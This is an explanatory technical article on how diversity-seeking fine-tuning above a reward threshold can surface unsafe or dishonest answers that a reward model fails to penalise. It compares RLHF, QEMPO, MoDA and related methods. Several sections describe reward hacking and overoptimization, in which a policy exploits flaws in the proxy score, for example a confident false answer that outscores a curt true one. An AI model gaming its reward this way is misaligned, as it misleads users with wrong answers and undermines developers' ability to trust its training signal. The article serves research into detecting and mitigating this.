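# Reward-model blind spots in safety and honesty when fine-tuning explores every output above a quality threshold

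## Reward models, quality thresholds and lost variety

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score meant to track how much people would like that answer. Chatbot developers use these scores to fine-tune language models, usually by training the model to make the score as high as possible. A newer group of methods instead trains the model to give as many different answers as it can that score above a quality threshold. These methods are attractive because they make the model's answers more varied. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes one such method, with which a small language model named 40 different shades of blue in 100 tries, compared with 18 before the training. The risk is that the reward model may give a false or dangerous answer a score above the threshold, and a language model that learns to produce every kind of passing answer may produce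 that kind too.

### How a reward model learns from pairs of answers

The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first fine-tune a language model on example answers until it can follow instructions. Next, a person (or, often, another AI model) reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, and the developers train the reward model on these picks. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. For InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI used roughly 10,000 examples, 33,000 prompts and 31,000 prompts for the three steps, respectively.

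A formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model, connects picks to scores. Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x. The probability that a judge prefers y₁ to y₂ is then

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose the two answers score 2 and 1. The gap is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that 73 judges in 100 will pick the first answer. A gap of 0 predicts an even split, and a gap of 3 predicts 95 in 100. Training adjusts the network to make the picks in the data as probable as possible, which means minimising −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) over all the pairs. If the judge picked the first answer, the loss is 0.31. If the judge picked the second, the loss is 1.31, and the next training step narrows the gap.

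This formula depends only on differences between scores. Lambert points out that adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, and Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, likewise note that the training constrains relative differences and needs no absolute scores. Since each comparison concerns a single prompt, the constant can differ from prompt to prompt without affecting the loss. This makes a threshold hard to set, because a score of 1.5 may belong to a fine answer to one question and a poor answer to another, and the training doesn't define which scores are good enough. *Forty Shades of Blue* deals with this by computing a separate threshold for each prompt from the scores of five answers that the model gave before training.

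### Training against the score

Researchers call the language model in training the policy, because they treat it as a probability distribution π over answers. In the usual form of RLHF the policy maximises

(average of r(x, y) over the policy's answers) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π_ref is the reference policy, the model as it was before this stage. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved away from it, and β sets the price of moving. Most RLHF implementations still used this penalty in 2026, according to Lambert. The best possible policy under this objective has an exact form:

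π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. Each answer keeps its old probability, multiplied by an exponential of its score.

The exponential removes variety. If the reference policy produces the earlier answers with scores 2 and 1 equally often, then with β = 0.1 the optimal policy produces the first e^10, or about 22,000, times as often as the second, although 27 judges in 100 would have preferred the second. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, give a more extreme example with a score gap of 0.1 and β = 0.001, which they describe as a commonly used value. The better-scored answer becomes more than 10^43 times as likely as the other, although under the Bradley-Terry model only 52 or 53 judges in 100 would prefer it. Two answers with equal scores keep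 the ratio they had under the reference policy, so a good answer that was rare stays rare. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards less variety to the maximisation of expected reward itself, which the KL penalty only opposes.

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) deliberately produced the effect by fine-tuning models towards one side of everyday value disagreements, such as individualism against collectivism. Models trained on fixed correct answers chose the trained side on nearly all new questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. With preference-based training, a weaker KL penalty also made it harder to get the model to express the other side when explicitly asked.

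### Where the variety goes

Reward models are one cause of lost variety in a language model's answers, but probably not the main one. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers released a copy after every training stage. They drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the variety in the base model, which has only learned to continue text.

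| Version of Olmo 3 | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training (DPO) | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | none | none | single stage | 93% |

The biggest losses came in supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates example answers without preferences or rewards. The Think models imitated only two teacher models, which probably explains the size of their drop. Direct preference optimization (DPO) targets the KL-penalised objective above but fits the policy directly to the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. The DPO column therefore comes closest to testing the exponential formula. DPO accounts for about a third of the loss in Instruct and very little in Think, which had little variety left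 to lose. The reinforcement learning results are weaker evidence about RLHF because that stage used automatically checkable rewards and no KL penalty.

Some of the lost variety was among wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, less than 10% of the drop remained on the programming test HumanEval, but 83% remained on IFEval, a test of following formatting instructions. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) counted only outputs that reach a quality threshold and found that preference-tuned models show more variety of meaning than base models, because more of their outputs pass. A model whose answers vary little can still be wrong. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around popular misconceptions, every model in the Olmo study was less accurate when the most frequent of its 16 answers was used,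 because the models had converged on the misconception.

Methods that try to restore variety change the training objective. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (Pan, Hong and colleagues, 2026) maximises entropy (how widely the policy spreads its probability) while requiring a minimum average score. *Forty Shades of Blue* rewards an answer for being different only if that answer passes the quality threshold.

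### The accepted set and the blind spot

Let τ be the quality threshold for a prompt x. The accepted set contains every answer whose score reaches it:

A(x) = { y : r(x, y) ≥ τ }.

Now let s(x, y) be a separate, true judgement of the answer, equal to 1 if the answer is safe and honest and 0 if it is not. The reward model has no access to s. The answers in its blind spots are those that pass anyway:

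B(x) = { y : r(x, y) ≥ τ and s(x, y) = 0 }.

In an invented example, someone staying in a mountain village at 3,000 metres asks whether to change the cooking time for pasta. Water boils at about 90 °C at that height, so the pasta needs longer. The quality threshold is 1.0.

| Answer | Score | True? | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm and well organised: water boils cooler up there, so allow a few extra minutes | 2.1 | yes | yes |
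| Warm and well organised: thin air makes water boil hotter, so drain the pasta early | 1.6 | no | yes |
| "90 °C. Longer." | 0.9 | yes | no |
| A ramble about mountain weather | −1.5 | off the point | no |

The false answer has the tone, structure and look of an explanation, so it passes the threshold even though it loses some score for being wrong. The true answer fails because it is curt. If the reference policy gives all four answers equally often, the KL-penalised optimum with β = 0.1 gives the false answer about 0.7% of the time. A policy that spreads evenly over the accepted set gives it half the time.

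That comparison depends on the true answer scoring higher. If the false answer's score rises to 2.2, the KL-penalised policy gives it 73% of the time, while the evenly spread policy still gives it half the time. A maximiser's output depends on the highest-scoring answers. How often an evenly spread policy gives bad answers depends on their share of the whole accepted set, which in a real model has to be measured.

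Preference data gives two ordinary reasons to expect such answers. It is finite, so a learned reward model can overrate an answer that people would not favour, as *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes. Lambert adds that the data can give too much weight to sounding supportive or confident, relative to being accurate. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) reports a real case similar to the pasta answer, from the released reward model of Tülu 3, an open family of language models. The answers that overrode the task were fluent, well-structured corrections, and the reward model rewarded them for that quality. The result was different with cruder answers written from templates, which kept length and fluency constant within each pair. The researchers do not claim that the reward model prefers unfaithful answers on safety content. How often reward models get such cases wrong has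 to be measured.

### Reward hacking and overoptimization

A blind spot in a reward model does no harm until training or search finds it, and the result is then reward hacking. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) defines reward hacking as optimisation that exploits a gap between the proxy reward and the intended goal, and mentions evidence that RLHF can make wrong answers more convincing.

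Working definitions are often stricter than the definition of a blind spot. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) looks for flaws that appear in the higher-scored answers but not in the lower-scored ones, and that make the answer worse for its reader. In *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, Shihab and Afrin (2026) count an exploit only when an edit turns a correct answer into a wrong one and raises the score. Turning the true pasta answer into the false one would not qualify, since the score falls from 2.1 to 1.6. The difference matters here because a policy that maximises the score is pushed towards errors that raise it, whereas a policy rewarded for variety above a threshold can also gain from errors that lower the score too little.

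Overoptimization is the same problem as it develops during training. The score keeps rising while true quality levels off and then falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) made the first careful measurements of this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements were too expensive to collect at that scale, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people, trained a second reward model on its labels, and tracked the gold score while optimising against the second. Lambert distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones of the same task. An overoptimized model gets better at earning the score even on new prompts, but the score is the wrong target. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how strong optimisation turns small flaws in the reward model into systematic exploitation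 once the policy leaves the region where the reward model is reliable.

### The question and four answers to it

Training for variety above a quality threshold reduces the pressure to maximise reward, and it also leads the policy to produce outputs above the threshold that it would otherwise rarely produce. Few experiments have directly tested whether this brings out unsafe or dishonest answers that the reward model fails to mark down. Most of the evidence concerns either how well reward models judge safety and honesty near the threshold or what the trained models actually produce. Researchers have defended four views on the question.

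- The threshold protects, because a policy that has no reason to chase ever higher scores can stay where the score is still informative, which is how Moskovitz et al. (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, use limits on their reward models.
- Spreading exploits errors, because a wider policy reaches more of them, and Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, found frequent overoptimization when they replaced the KL penalty with a reward for entropy.
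- Spreading helps to find errors, because a search that keeps the worst failure in each region, like that of Shihab and Afrin, gives developers a varied stock of failures to repair.
- Safety and honesty need separate constraints, because a single score lets a pleasant tone make up for a false or harmful statement, wherever the threshold lies.

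## How training spreads a model over all outputs above a threshold

Training can widen the range of answers a policy produces under an average constraint, which applies to the mean score over many answers, or with a quality gate, which applies to each answer separately. Neither method spreads the policy exactly evenly over the accepted answers, and they differ in how often the policy produces answers near or below the threshold.

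### Entropy under an average constraint

Pan and colleagues call their method QEMPO. For a given prompt, it looks for the policy π that solves

maximise H(π) = −Σ π(y) ln π(y), subject to Σ π(y) r(y) ≥ R.

Both sums run over every possible answer y. H is the entropy and R is the required mean score.

The solution uses Lagrange multipliers. Give the score constraint a weight λ, and give a second weight ν to the requirement that the probabilities add up to one. At the optimum the derivative with respect to each π(y) is zero:

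−ln π(y) − 1 + λ r(y) + ν = 0.

Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = e^(λ r(y)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Each extra point of score multiplies an answer's probability by e^λ, and two answers with the same score are equally likely.

If λ were zero, the policy would be uniform over all possible strings of text. Nearly all of these are gibberish, so their mean score would be far below any useful R. The constraint therefore normally binds, which means that it changes the solution and λ is above zero. Two derivatives show where λ ends up:

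d(mean score)/dλ = Var(r) and d(entropy)/dλ = −λ · Var(r).

Var(r) is the variance of the scores among the policy's own answers. Raising λ raises the mean score and lowers the entropy, so the best policy uses the smallest λ that brings the mean to exactly R. Individual answers can still score well below R, as long as others score far enough above it to keep the mean at R.

In the theory, R is the mean score that ordinary RLHF reaches. Pan and colleagues prove that, among all policies with at least that mean, the RLHF policy is the closest to the reference policy in KL divergence. RLHF and QEMPO can therefore have the same average score and differ only in which distribution they stay close to, which is the reference policy for RLHF and a uniform distribution for QEMPO. If two answers have equal scores but the first is 100 times as likely under the reference policy, RLHF keeps that ratio, while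 QEMPO makes the two equally likely.

A variant, QEMPO-KL, keeps the reference policy by adding a limit on the KL divergence. Its solution is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^a · e^(b · r(y)), with a = λ₂/(λ₂ + 1) and b = λ₁/(λ₂ + 1),

where λ₁ is the multiplier on the score constraint and λ₂ the one on the KL limit. The exponent a lies between 0 and 1 and flattens the reference policy. With the paper's main settings a is about 0.71, so the ratio of 100 shrinks to about 27. In the theory, the KL limit is again the value that RLHF reaches. Taken exactly, this leaves no room for extra entropy, because the RLHF policy is the only one that meets both limits. The variant can gain entropy in practice because the researchers set the two multipliers directly.

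Pan and colleagues note that a good reference policy improves the result, but one that gives high probability to unwanted answers passes this fault on to the trained model. Dropping the reference policy also saves memory.

In practice, QEMPO spreads probability across answers much less evenly than its name suggests. The main experiments set λ to 250 without choosing an R. At the exact optimum, an answer that scores one point higher than another would be more than 10^108 times as likely. The RLHF comparison used β = 0.01, which gives a factor of about 10^43 for the same gap, though real training stops long before either optimum. Since QEMPO favours high scores more strongly than RLHF at these settings, its extra variety must come mainly from removing the reference policy.

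Pan and colleagues trained four small open models on preference pairs and drew 16 answers to each question of MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations. They measured variety in words, meaning and sentence structure on a scale of 100. QEMPO made modest gains over RLHF, scoring 1.2 to 2.5 points higher on the average of the three measures and 0.02 to 0.24 points higher on a ten-point quality rating by GPT-4o. On the largest model, Llama-3.1-8B, QEMPO had slightly less variety than the model before training (39.2 against 39.5). QEMPO-KL had more variety (39.7) but was rated lower for quality (7.31 against 7.84 for QEMPO).

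A second set of experiments used reinforcement learning on mathematics questions, with a program checking the answers. QEMPO and RLHF were about equally accurate with one attempt, and QEMPO became more accurate than RLHF as the number of attempts grew. To keep training stable, the researchers had to restrict the entropy term to correct answers, which turned the average constraint into something close to a gate on each answer. Neither set of experiments tested entropy maximisation against a learned reward model, because the first trained directly on preference pairs, as DPO does, and the second used the checker.

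### A gate on each answer

The method in *Forty Shades of Blue*, MoDA, does use a learned reward model. During training the model gives six answers to each prompt, each under a different line of instruction from "You are role 1" to "You are role 6". The reward for an answer y is

λ_q · q(y) + λ_d · g(y) · d(y) + penalties,

where q is a quality reward, g is the gate and d is the diversity reward. The penalties, which are zero or negative, apply to excessive length, the wrong language and faulty formatting.

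If s_min, s_mean and s_max are the lowest, average and highest scores of the five reference answers from before training, the threshold is

τ = s_min + α (s_max − s_mean).

The gate g(y) is 1 if the answer's score s reaches τ and 0 otherwise. The quality reward is

q(y) = μ · tanh((s − τ)/σ), with σ = γ (s_mean − s_min + ε).

The quality reward is positive above the threshold and negative below it. Because tanh levels off, a very high score is rewarded only slightly more than a fairly high one. The constant α sets the threshold, μ sets the size of the quality reward, γ sets how sharply the reward changes around the threshold, and ε prevents division by zero.

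For the diversity reward, a separate model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The reward is the distance to the nearest of the five sibling answers:

d(y) = smallest value of (1 − cos(y, y′))/2 over the siblings y′.

Here cos(y, y′) is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, which is 1 if they point the same way. Using the nearest sibling prevents five near-copies from getting a reward just because the sixth answer is unusual.

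The threshold can be very low. If α is 0, it equals the score of the worst of the five reference answers. A new answer from the untrained model then has a five in six chance of passing, because each of six random draws is equally likely to be the lowest. A positive α raises the threshold, but one poor reference answer can still keep it low. If the scores are −1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0, the threshold is −0.3 with α = 0.5 and only 0.4 with α = 1, far below four of the five scores. *Forty Shades of Blue* does not state the value of α.

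Once an answer passes the threshold, diversity can matter much more than score. The weights are λ_q = 1 for quality and λ_d = 100 for diversity. Suppose the threshold is −0.3. An answer that scores 3.2 and is 0.05 from its nearest sibling gets a diversity reward of 5, while one that scores 0 and is 0.20 away gets 20. Their quality rewards differ by less than μ, so the lower-scoring answer gets the higher total reward if μ is 15 or less. An answer that scores −0.4 gets no diversity reward, however unusual it is. Training then uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which makes answers with above-average rewards in their group more likely and the others less likely. MoDA also keeps a small KL penalty.

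The researchers compared the gate with rewards that add quality and diversity together. The table shows results for the language model Qwen3-8B when it answers under the role lines. Accuracy is the average over seven general tests, and variety is the average distance in meaning between answers to open-ended prompts.

| Training reward | Accuracy | Variety |
|---|---|---|
| None (role lines only) | 56.6% | 0.145 |
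| Quality only | 61.8% | 0.131 |
| Diversity only | 10.7% | 0.993 |
| Quality plus diversity, weight 1 | 68.0% | 0.204 |
| Quality plus diversity, weight 10 | 5.7% | 0.976 |
| Quality plus diversity, weight 100 | 5.4% | 0.970 |
| Gated diversity (MoDA) | 71.6% | 0.257 |

The added reward either increased variety slightly or made the answers useless, depending on its weight. The gate avoided that collapse, which is good evidence that a threshold on single answers preserves general ability. It is weaker evidence about flaws that the reward model doesn't detect.

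In the main comparison, variety on the open-ended prompts rose from 0.132 to 0.482, and accuracy without the role lines rose from 62.9% to 73.2%. When the task was to write the title and abstract of a plausible future research paper, variety rose only from 0.155 to 0.176, and the quality rating fell from 4.25 to 3.96. When the model reasoned before answering, variety on the open-ended prompts reached 0.909, but quality on a creative-writing test fell from 4.90 to 3.39.

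The model answers in one of several trained styles when given a role line and gives a single ordinary answer otherwise. Evaluating the model in only one of these modes may therefore miss problems in the other.

*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (Solati Dehkordi and Lampos, October 2026) describes a second gated method. Its quality score is the average of three yes-or-no checks on whether the story follows the prompt, is complete, and is free of comments about the writing task. Malformed stories score −1. Stories that reach the threshold of 2/3 also earn up to 1 point for differing from the other nine stories in genre, style, tone and names. A story that fails one check can therefore still earn the full diversity reward, for a total of 1.67 before any length penalty, compared with 1.5 for a story that passes every check but has a diversity score of 0.5.

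With Llama-3.1-8B, the average diversity score rose from 0.378 to 0.705 and average quality from 0.922 to 0.990. Much of the gain in variety came from further training on fiction before the gated stage, which alone raised the diversity score to 0.570. The gated reward alone raised it only to 0.447. Because the method trains on this same diversity score, the human ratings are stronger evidence. Evaluators who read sets of five stories rated the method 3.87 out of 5 for variety, compared with 2.82 and 2.95 for two competing methods.

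### Products, pairs and volumes

Other methods combine score and variety without such a gate. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the two. Its method, DARLING, draws eight answers to a prompt and uses a classifier to decide which have the same meaning. An answer's diversity is the share of the other answers that differ from it. In one example, two of four jokes about programming use the same pun on "bug", so each of those two gets a diversity of 2/3, while the other two get 1.

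Multiplying the score by diversity lets greater diversity make up for a lower score at any level. An answer with a score of 9 and a diversity of 2/3 gets a reward of 6, the same as an answer with a score of 6 and a diversity of 1. The result also depends on where zero lies on the score scale, which Bradley-Terry training doesn't determine. Adding 10 to both scores changes the rewards to 12.7 and 16, so the second answer now gets the higher reward. Below zero the effect reverses, because greater diversity makes a negative reward more negative, so zero acts as an accidental threshold.

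Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO) builds preference pairs by drawing several answers and labeling the most unusual high-scoring one as preferred and the most common low-scoring one as rejected. DPO then trains the policy on these pairs. The threshold determines which answers can be labeled as preferred, but DivPO does not score the policy's new answers against it during training.

Li and colleagues tested both methods on Llama-3.1-8B. They measured how often GPT-4o preferred the model's answers to those of a fixed comparison model, correcting for length. They also counted the model's answers with distinct meanings on NoveltyBench, a test of variety.

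| Model | Preferred by GPT-4o | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 31.9% | 5.28 |
| Trained on score alone | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| DivPO | 43.5% | 4.34 |
| DARLING | 55.2% | 5.49 |

Adding the two rewards worked almost as well as multiplying them here, with 53.2% and 5.23 distinct answers. The researchers had first put score and diversity on the same scale, which probably explains why addition did not cause the collapse seen with MoDA's larger weights. The ranking of methods also changes between studies. On the open-ended prompts in *Forty Shades of Blue*, DivPO scored 0.274 for variety, while two versions of DARLING scored 0.185 and 0.203. Both versions were also slightly less accurate than the untrained model on the general tests.

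Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, reward the variety of a whole group. Their method, DQO, maximises the average over groups of k answers of

r(y₁) + … + r(y_k) + α · log det(L) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

L is a matrix of similarities between the answers' embeddings. Its determinant, det(L), is the squared volume of the shape that the embeddings span. For two answers with cosine similarity c, det(L) equals 1 − c², so it is 0.19 when c is 0.9 and 1 when c is 0. If any two answers in a larger group have identical embeddings, det(L) is zero, however different the rest are.

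Rewarding the determinant avoids a weakness of average distance, which can be large even when the answers form just two tight clusters far apart. Chen and colleagues showed the difference by asking models 100 times for a city to visit. A model trained on score alone kept recommending the same city. The model rewarded for average distance recommended mostly two cities, and the one rewarded for the determinant recommended the widest selection.

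The working version adds 1 to each diagonal entry of L because the logarithm of a volume near zero is a huge negative number. It also credits each answer only with what it adds to the other answers in the group. That credit lies between 0 and α · log(1 + k), so an answer in a group of ten can gain at most about 2.4α points from being different. This limits how much score the policy can give up for variety, but it doesn't set a minimum score.

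Chen and colleagues report more variety in meaning without a loss of quality on reasoning, summarising, story-writing and instruction-following. However, in short-story experiments by Solati Dehkordi and Lampos, DQO produced good stories but raised their diversity score only from 0.378 to 0.380. That score counts genre, style, tone and names, which embedding distances capture poorly.

### Strong and weak verifiers

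The clearest theory of an accepted set comes from *Verifier-Constrained Flow Expansion for Discovery Beyond the Data* (De Santi, Protopapas and colleagues, 2026). It starts with a flow model, which turns random noise into designs such as molecules, and a verifier that accepts or rejects each design. A strong verifier accepts all the valid designs and no others, while a weak verifier accepts all the valid designs and some invalid ones.

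With a strong verifier, their method maximises entropy over the accepted set and ignores the original model. The optimum is an even spread over every valid design. With a weak verifier the same objective would also spread the model over the invalid designs that the verifier misses. De Santi and colleagues therefore subtract a KL penalty with weight α. Solving this objective in the same way as QEMPO gives

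p(x) ∝ p_pre(x)^(α/(1 + α)) for accepted designs, and 0 for the rest,

where p_pre is the original model. This is QEMPO-KL's flattened reference policy with a hard cut in place of the exponential of the score. With α = 0 the spread is even, and a large α keeps the original proportions among accepted designs.

A reward model with a threshold is worse than a weak verifier because it also rejects good answers, such as the curt but correct advice about pasta. The case for keeping a reference policy therefore applies to language models too, as long as the reference policy rarely gives the bad answers that the reward model accepts. If it gives them often, the penalty for departing from the reference policy helps preserve them.

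In an experiment with drug-like molecules, the weak verifier rejected any molecule with two atoms closer than 0.975 ångströms. A fuller chemical check then measured how many of the generated molecules were valid. The constrained method raised the effective number of distinct molecules from 476 to 529 and validity from 72% to 82%. An earlier method that explored without a verifier reached 508 distinct molecules and 66% validity. Removing the KL penalty made little difference with very cautious training settings, but results gradually worsened with less cautious ones. Even a crude filter can thus make wider exploration safer when it catches a common fault. The evidence is indirect for language models, since a measurement of atomic distance is harder to exploit than a learned judgement of honesty.

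### Where flawed answers end up

An invented example shows how these designs change the share of flawed answers. A prompt has 1,110 accepted answers, and the threshold is a score of 3. The two columns on the right give the number of flawed answers at each score in two cases.

| Score | Accepted answers | Flawed in case A | Flawed in case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | 100 | 1 | 5 |
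| 3 | 1,000 | 50 | 10 |

A policy that maximises the score spreads over the ten best answers. A policy that spreads evenly over the accepted set gives an answer with a score of exactly 3 about 90% of the time, because most accepted answers have that score. With λ = ln 10, the QEMPO formula makes each answer ten times as likely as one that scores a point less. This exactly offsets the tenfold increase in the number of answers with each point lower, so each score gets a third of the outputs and the mean score is 4.

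| Policy | Flawed outputs in case A | Flawed outputs in case B |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises the score | 0% | 50% |
| Proportional to e^(λr) | 2.0% | 18.7% |
| Even over the accepted set | 4.6% | 1.8% |

In the middle row of case A, the flawed shares are 0% at a score of 5, 1% at 4 and 5% at 3, which average to 2.0%. The order of the policies reverses in case B, where flaws are most common among the top-scoring answers. Spreading out is riskier if the reward model's errors are mostly near the threshold, and safer if they are mostly at the top.

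The same algebra that gave the two derivatives for QEMPO gives a general rule. If f(y) is 1 for a flawed answer and 0 for a sound one, then

d(flawed share)/dλ = Cov(r, f).

The covariance is positive if flawed answers score above average among the policy's own outputs. Pushing harder for score then makes flawed answers more common, whereas it makes them rarer if they score below average. Measuring this covariance would show whether a small change in λ raises or lowers the risk, but that requires judging safety or honesty without relying on the reward model.

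The example leaves out answers below the threshold, where an average constraint and a gate differ most. Suppose there are also 10,000 answers with a score of 2. An ideal gated policy never gives them. Under an average constraint of R = 4, λ rises to about ln 15.2 to keep the mean at 4, and 12% of the outputs still have a score of 2. An average constraint therefore also lets in flaws from answers below the threshold, though it still favours high scores.

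A real gated method won't match the even spread exactly either. MoDA rewards distance in meaning, so 1,000 rewordings of one idea count for little more than a single answer. Compared with a spread over strings, a spread over meanings gives the 50 flawed answers at the threshold in case A less weight if they all repeat the same mistake, and more if they are 50 different mistakes among many rewordings of a few correct ideas.

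Spreading a policy over more outputs can make it wrong less often and still add mistakes that the narrower policy never made. In case B, moving from maximisation to an even spread cuts the share of flawed outputs from 50% to 1.8% but raises the number of different flawed answers from 5 to 20. In case A, that number rises from 0 to 51.

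## The view that a threshold is safer than maximising the reward

A reward model can score a language model's ordinary answers accurately but be unreliable at the very top of its scale. Training that requires only a good enough score doesn't push the policy towards the top. Experiments on overoptimization show why that could matter, and a short proof shows that the harm one kind of thresholded policy can do is limited, though the proof depends on how the policy chooses among the answers that pass.

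### How true quality falls while the score rises

The gold reward model in the experiments by Gao and colleagues had 6 billion parameters, and the reward models trained on its labels had between 3 million and 3 billion. The researchers optimised against these smaller models with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. They measured how far the policy had moved as d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gain in gold score followed

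R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. If, for example, α were 1 and β were 0.25, keeping the best of 6 answers would give a d of about 1 and a true gain of 0.75. The best of 150 would give a d of 2 and a gain of 1, which is the peak. The best of 22,000 would give a d of 3 and a gain of only 0.75 again, even though the chosen answer would have a much higher score. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula on up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training comparisons reduced the fall in true gain.

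Random error alone cannot produce this fall. Suppose the score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Each extra point of score then predicts half a point of extra quality, so the highest-scoring answer still has the highest expected quality, and accepting every answer above a threshold only lowers the average. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to patterns that hold among ordinary answers but fail at the extremes. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model may also give high scores to answers far longer than any it was trained on. The case for a threshold depends on errors like this. Lambert gives another example, in which models repeat rare fragments of words because a quirk of the reward model raises the score.

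In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty worked like early stopping. It stopped the optimisation sooner but did not improve the gold score the policy reached at a given distance from its starting point. They also warn that this distance is a poor measure of optimisation across methods, because a policy can move a long way without changing either the reward model's score or the gold score. This helps the case for a threshold, since a policy that moves away from its starting point to become more varied is not necessarily moving towards the reward model's errors.

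### What later experiments found

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) reproduced the fall with open models, flipping 25% of the preference labels to imitate disagreement between human judges. With a single reward model, they needed a KL weight of 0.2 to prevent overoptimization, which noticeably reduced performance. They then trained five reward models that differed only in their random seeds, and used either the lowest of the five scores or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. With these cautious scores, a KL weight of 0.01 was enough and barely reduced performance. Likewise, a threshold on the lowest of several scores would probably be safer than one on a single score, though reward models trained on the same data can share an error.

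Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning formula to methods such as DPO, with GPT-4's preferences standing in for true quality. The formula's typical error was half that of a simple quadratic curve. The main QEMPO experiments also trained directly on preference pairs, so they could have the same problem.

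A likely cause is that the policy leaves the region the preference data covers. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, classed an answer produced during training as supported if every word choice in it was possible under a model of the preference data, and as unsupported otherwise. The reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of comparisons between supported answers but only 58.1% of comparisons between unsupported ones, where guessing would achieve 50%. Unsupported answers became more common as training went on.

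This finding counts partly against thresholds. The reward model can mis-score an unfamiliar answer as badly when the score is moderate as when it is very high. Dai and colleagues therefore object to limits on the maximum reward. Such limits apply whether or not the reward model is reliable, and they can stop the policy from finding better answers where it is.

More preference data allows more optimisation, but only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive that the best achievable gain in true quality grows roughly as

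√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the policy may use. Allowing K to grow faster than log M risks overoptimization. When they raised M from 600 to 300,000, log M went from 6.4 to 12.6. By this rule, 500 times as much data supports about twice the KL divergence and 1.4 times the gain. The rule explained 99% of the variation in peak gold score for their smallest reward model, although a plain log M fitted almost as well. They tested it by selecting and reweighting answers from a fixed model, without training a policy. If it also holds for training, developers cannot cheaply buy their way out of overoptimization with data, which makes stopping at a moderate score more attractive.

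### Constrained RLHF

Moskovitz et al. turned the idea of stopping into a training method. They use the term "proxy point" for the reward score at which true quality starts to fall. To find it, they trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday conversations, using one of two rewards. One was METEOR, which measures how closely the wording matches a human reply. The other depended on whether a classifier assigned the model's reply the same intent, such as asking a question, as the human reply. They measured true quality as the average of six other text metrics, three for closeness to the human reply and three for variety. Quality rose and then fell under each reward.

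The proxy point for one reward can change when training also uses another, because both may encourage the same thing. Suppose two rewards both favour longer answers and true quality is s − s²/4, where s is the sum of their scores. With either reward alone, quality peaks at a score of 2. If training pushes both scores to 2, s is 4 and quality falls to zero, whereas two scores of 1 would keep quality at its peak. Moskovitz et al. therefore fitted a surface to quality as a function of both scores and used the scores at its highest point as targets, which were 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent. These joint targets worked better than targets found for each reward separately.

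Their most successful version then solves

minimise KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to average rᵢ = θᵢ for each reward i,

where θᵢ is the proxy point. Each reward's Lagrange multiplier rises while the average score is below the target and falls once the average passes it. It can become negative, in which case training actively pushes the score back down.

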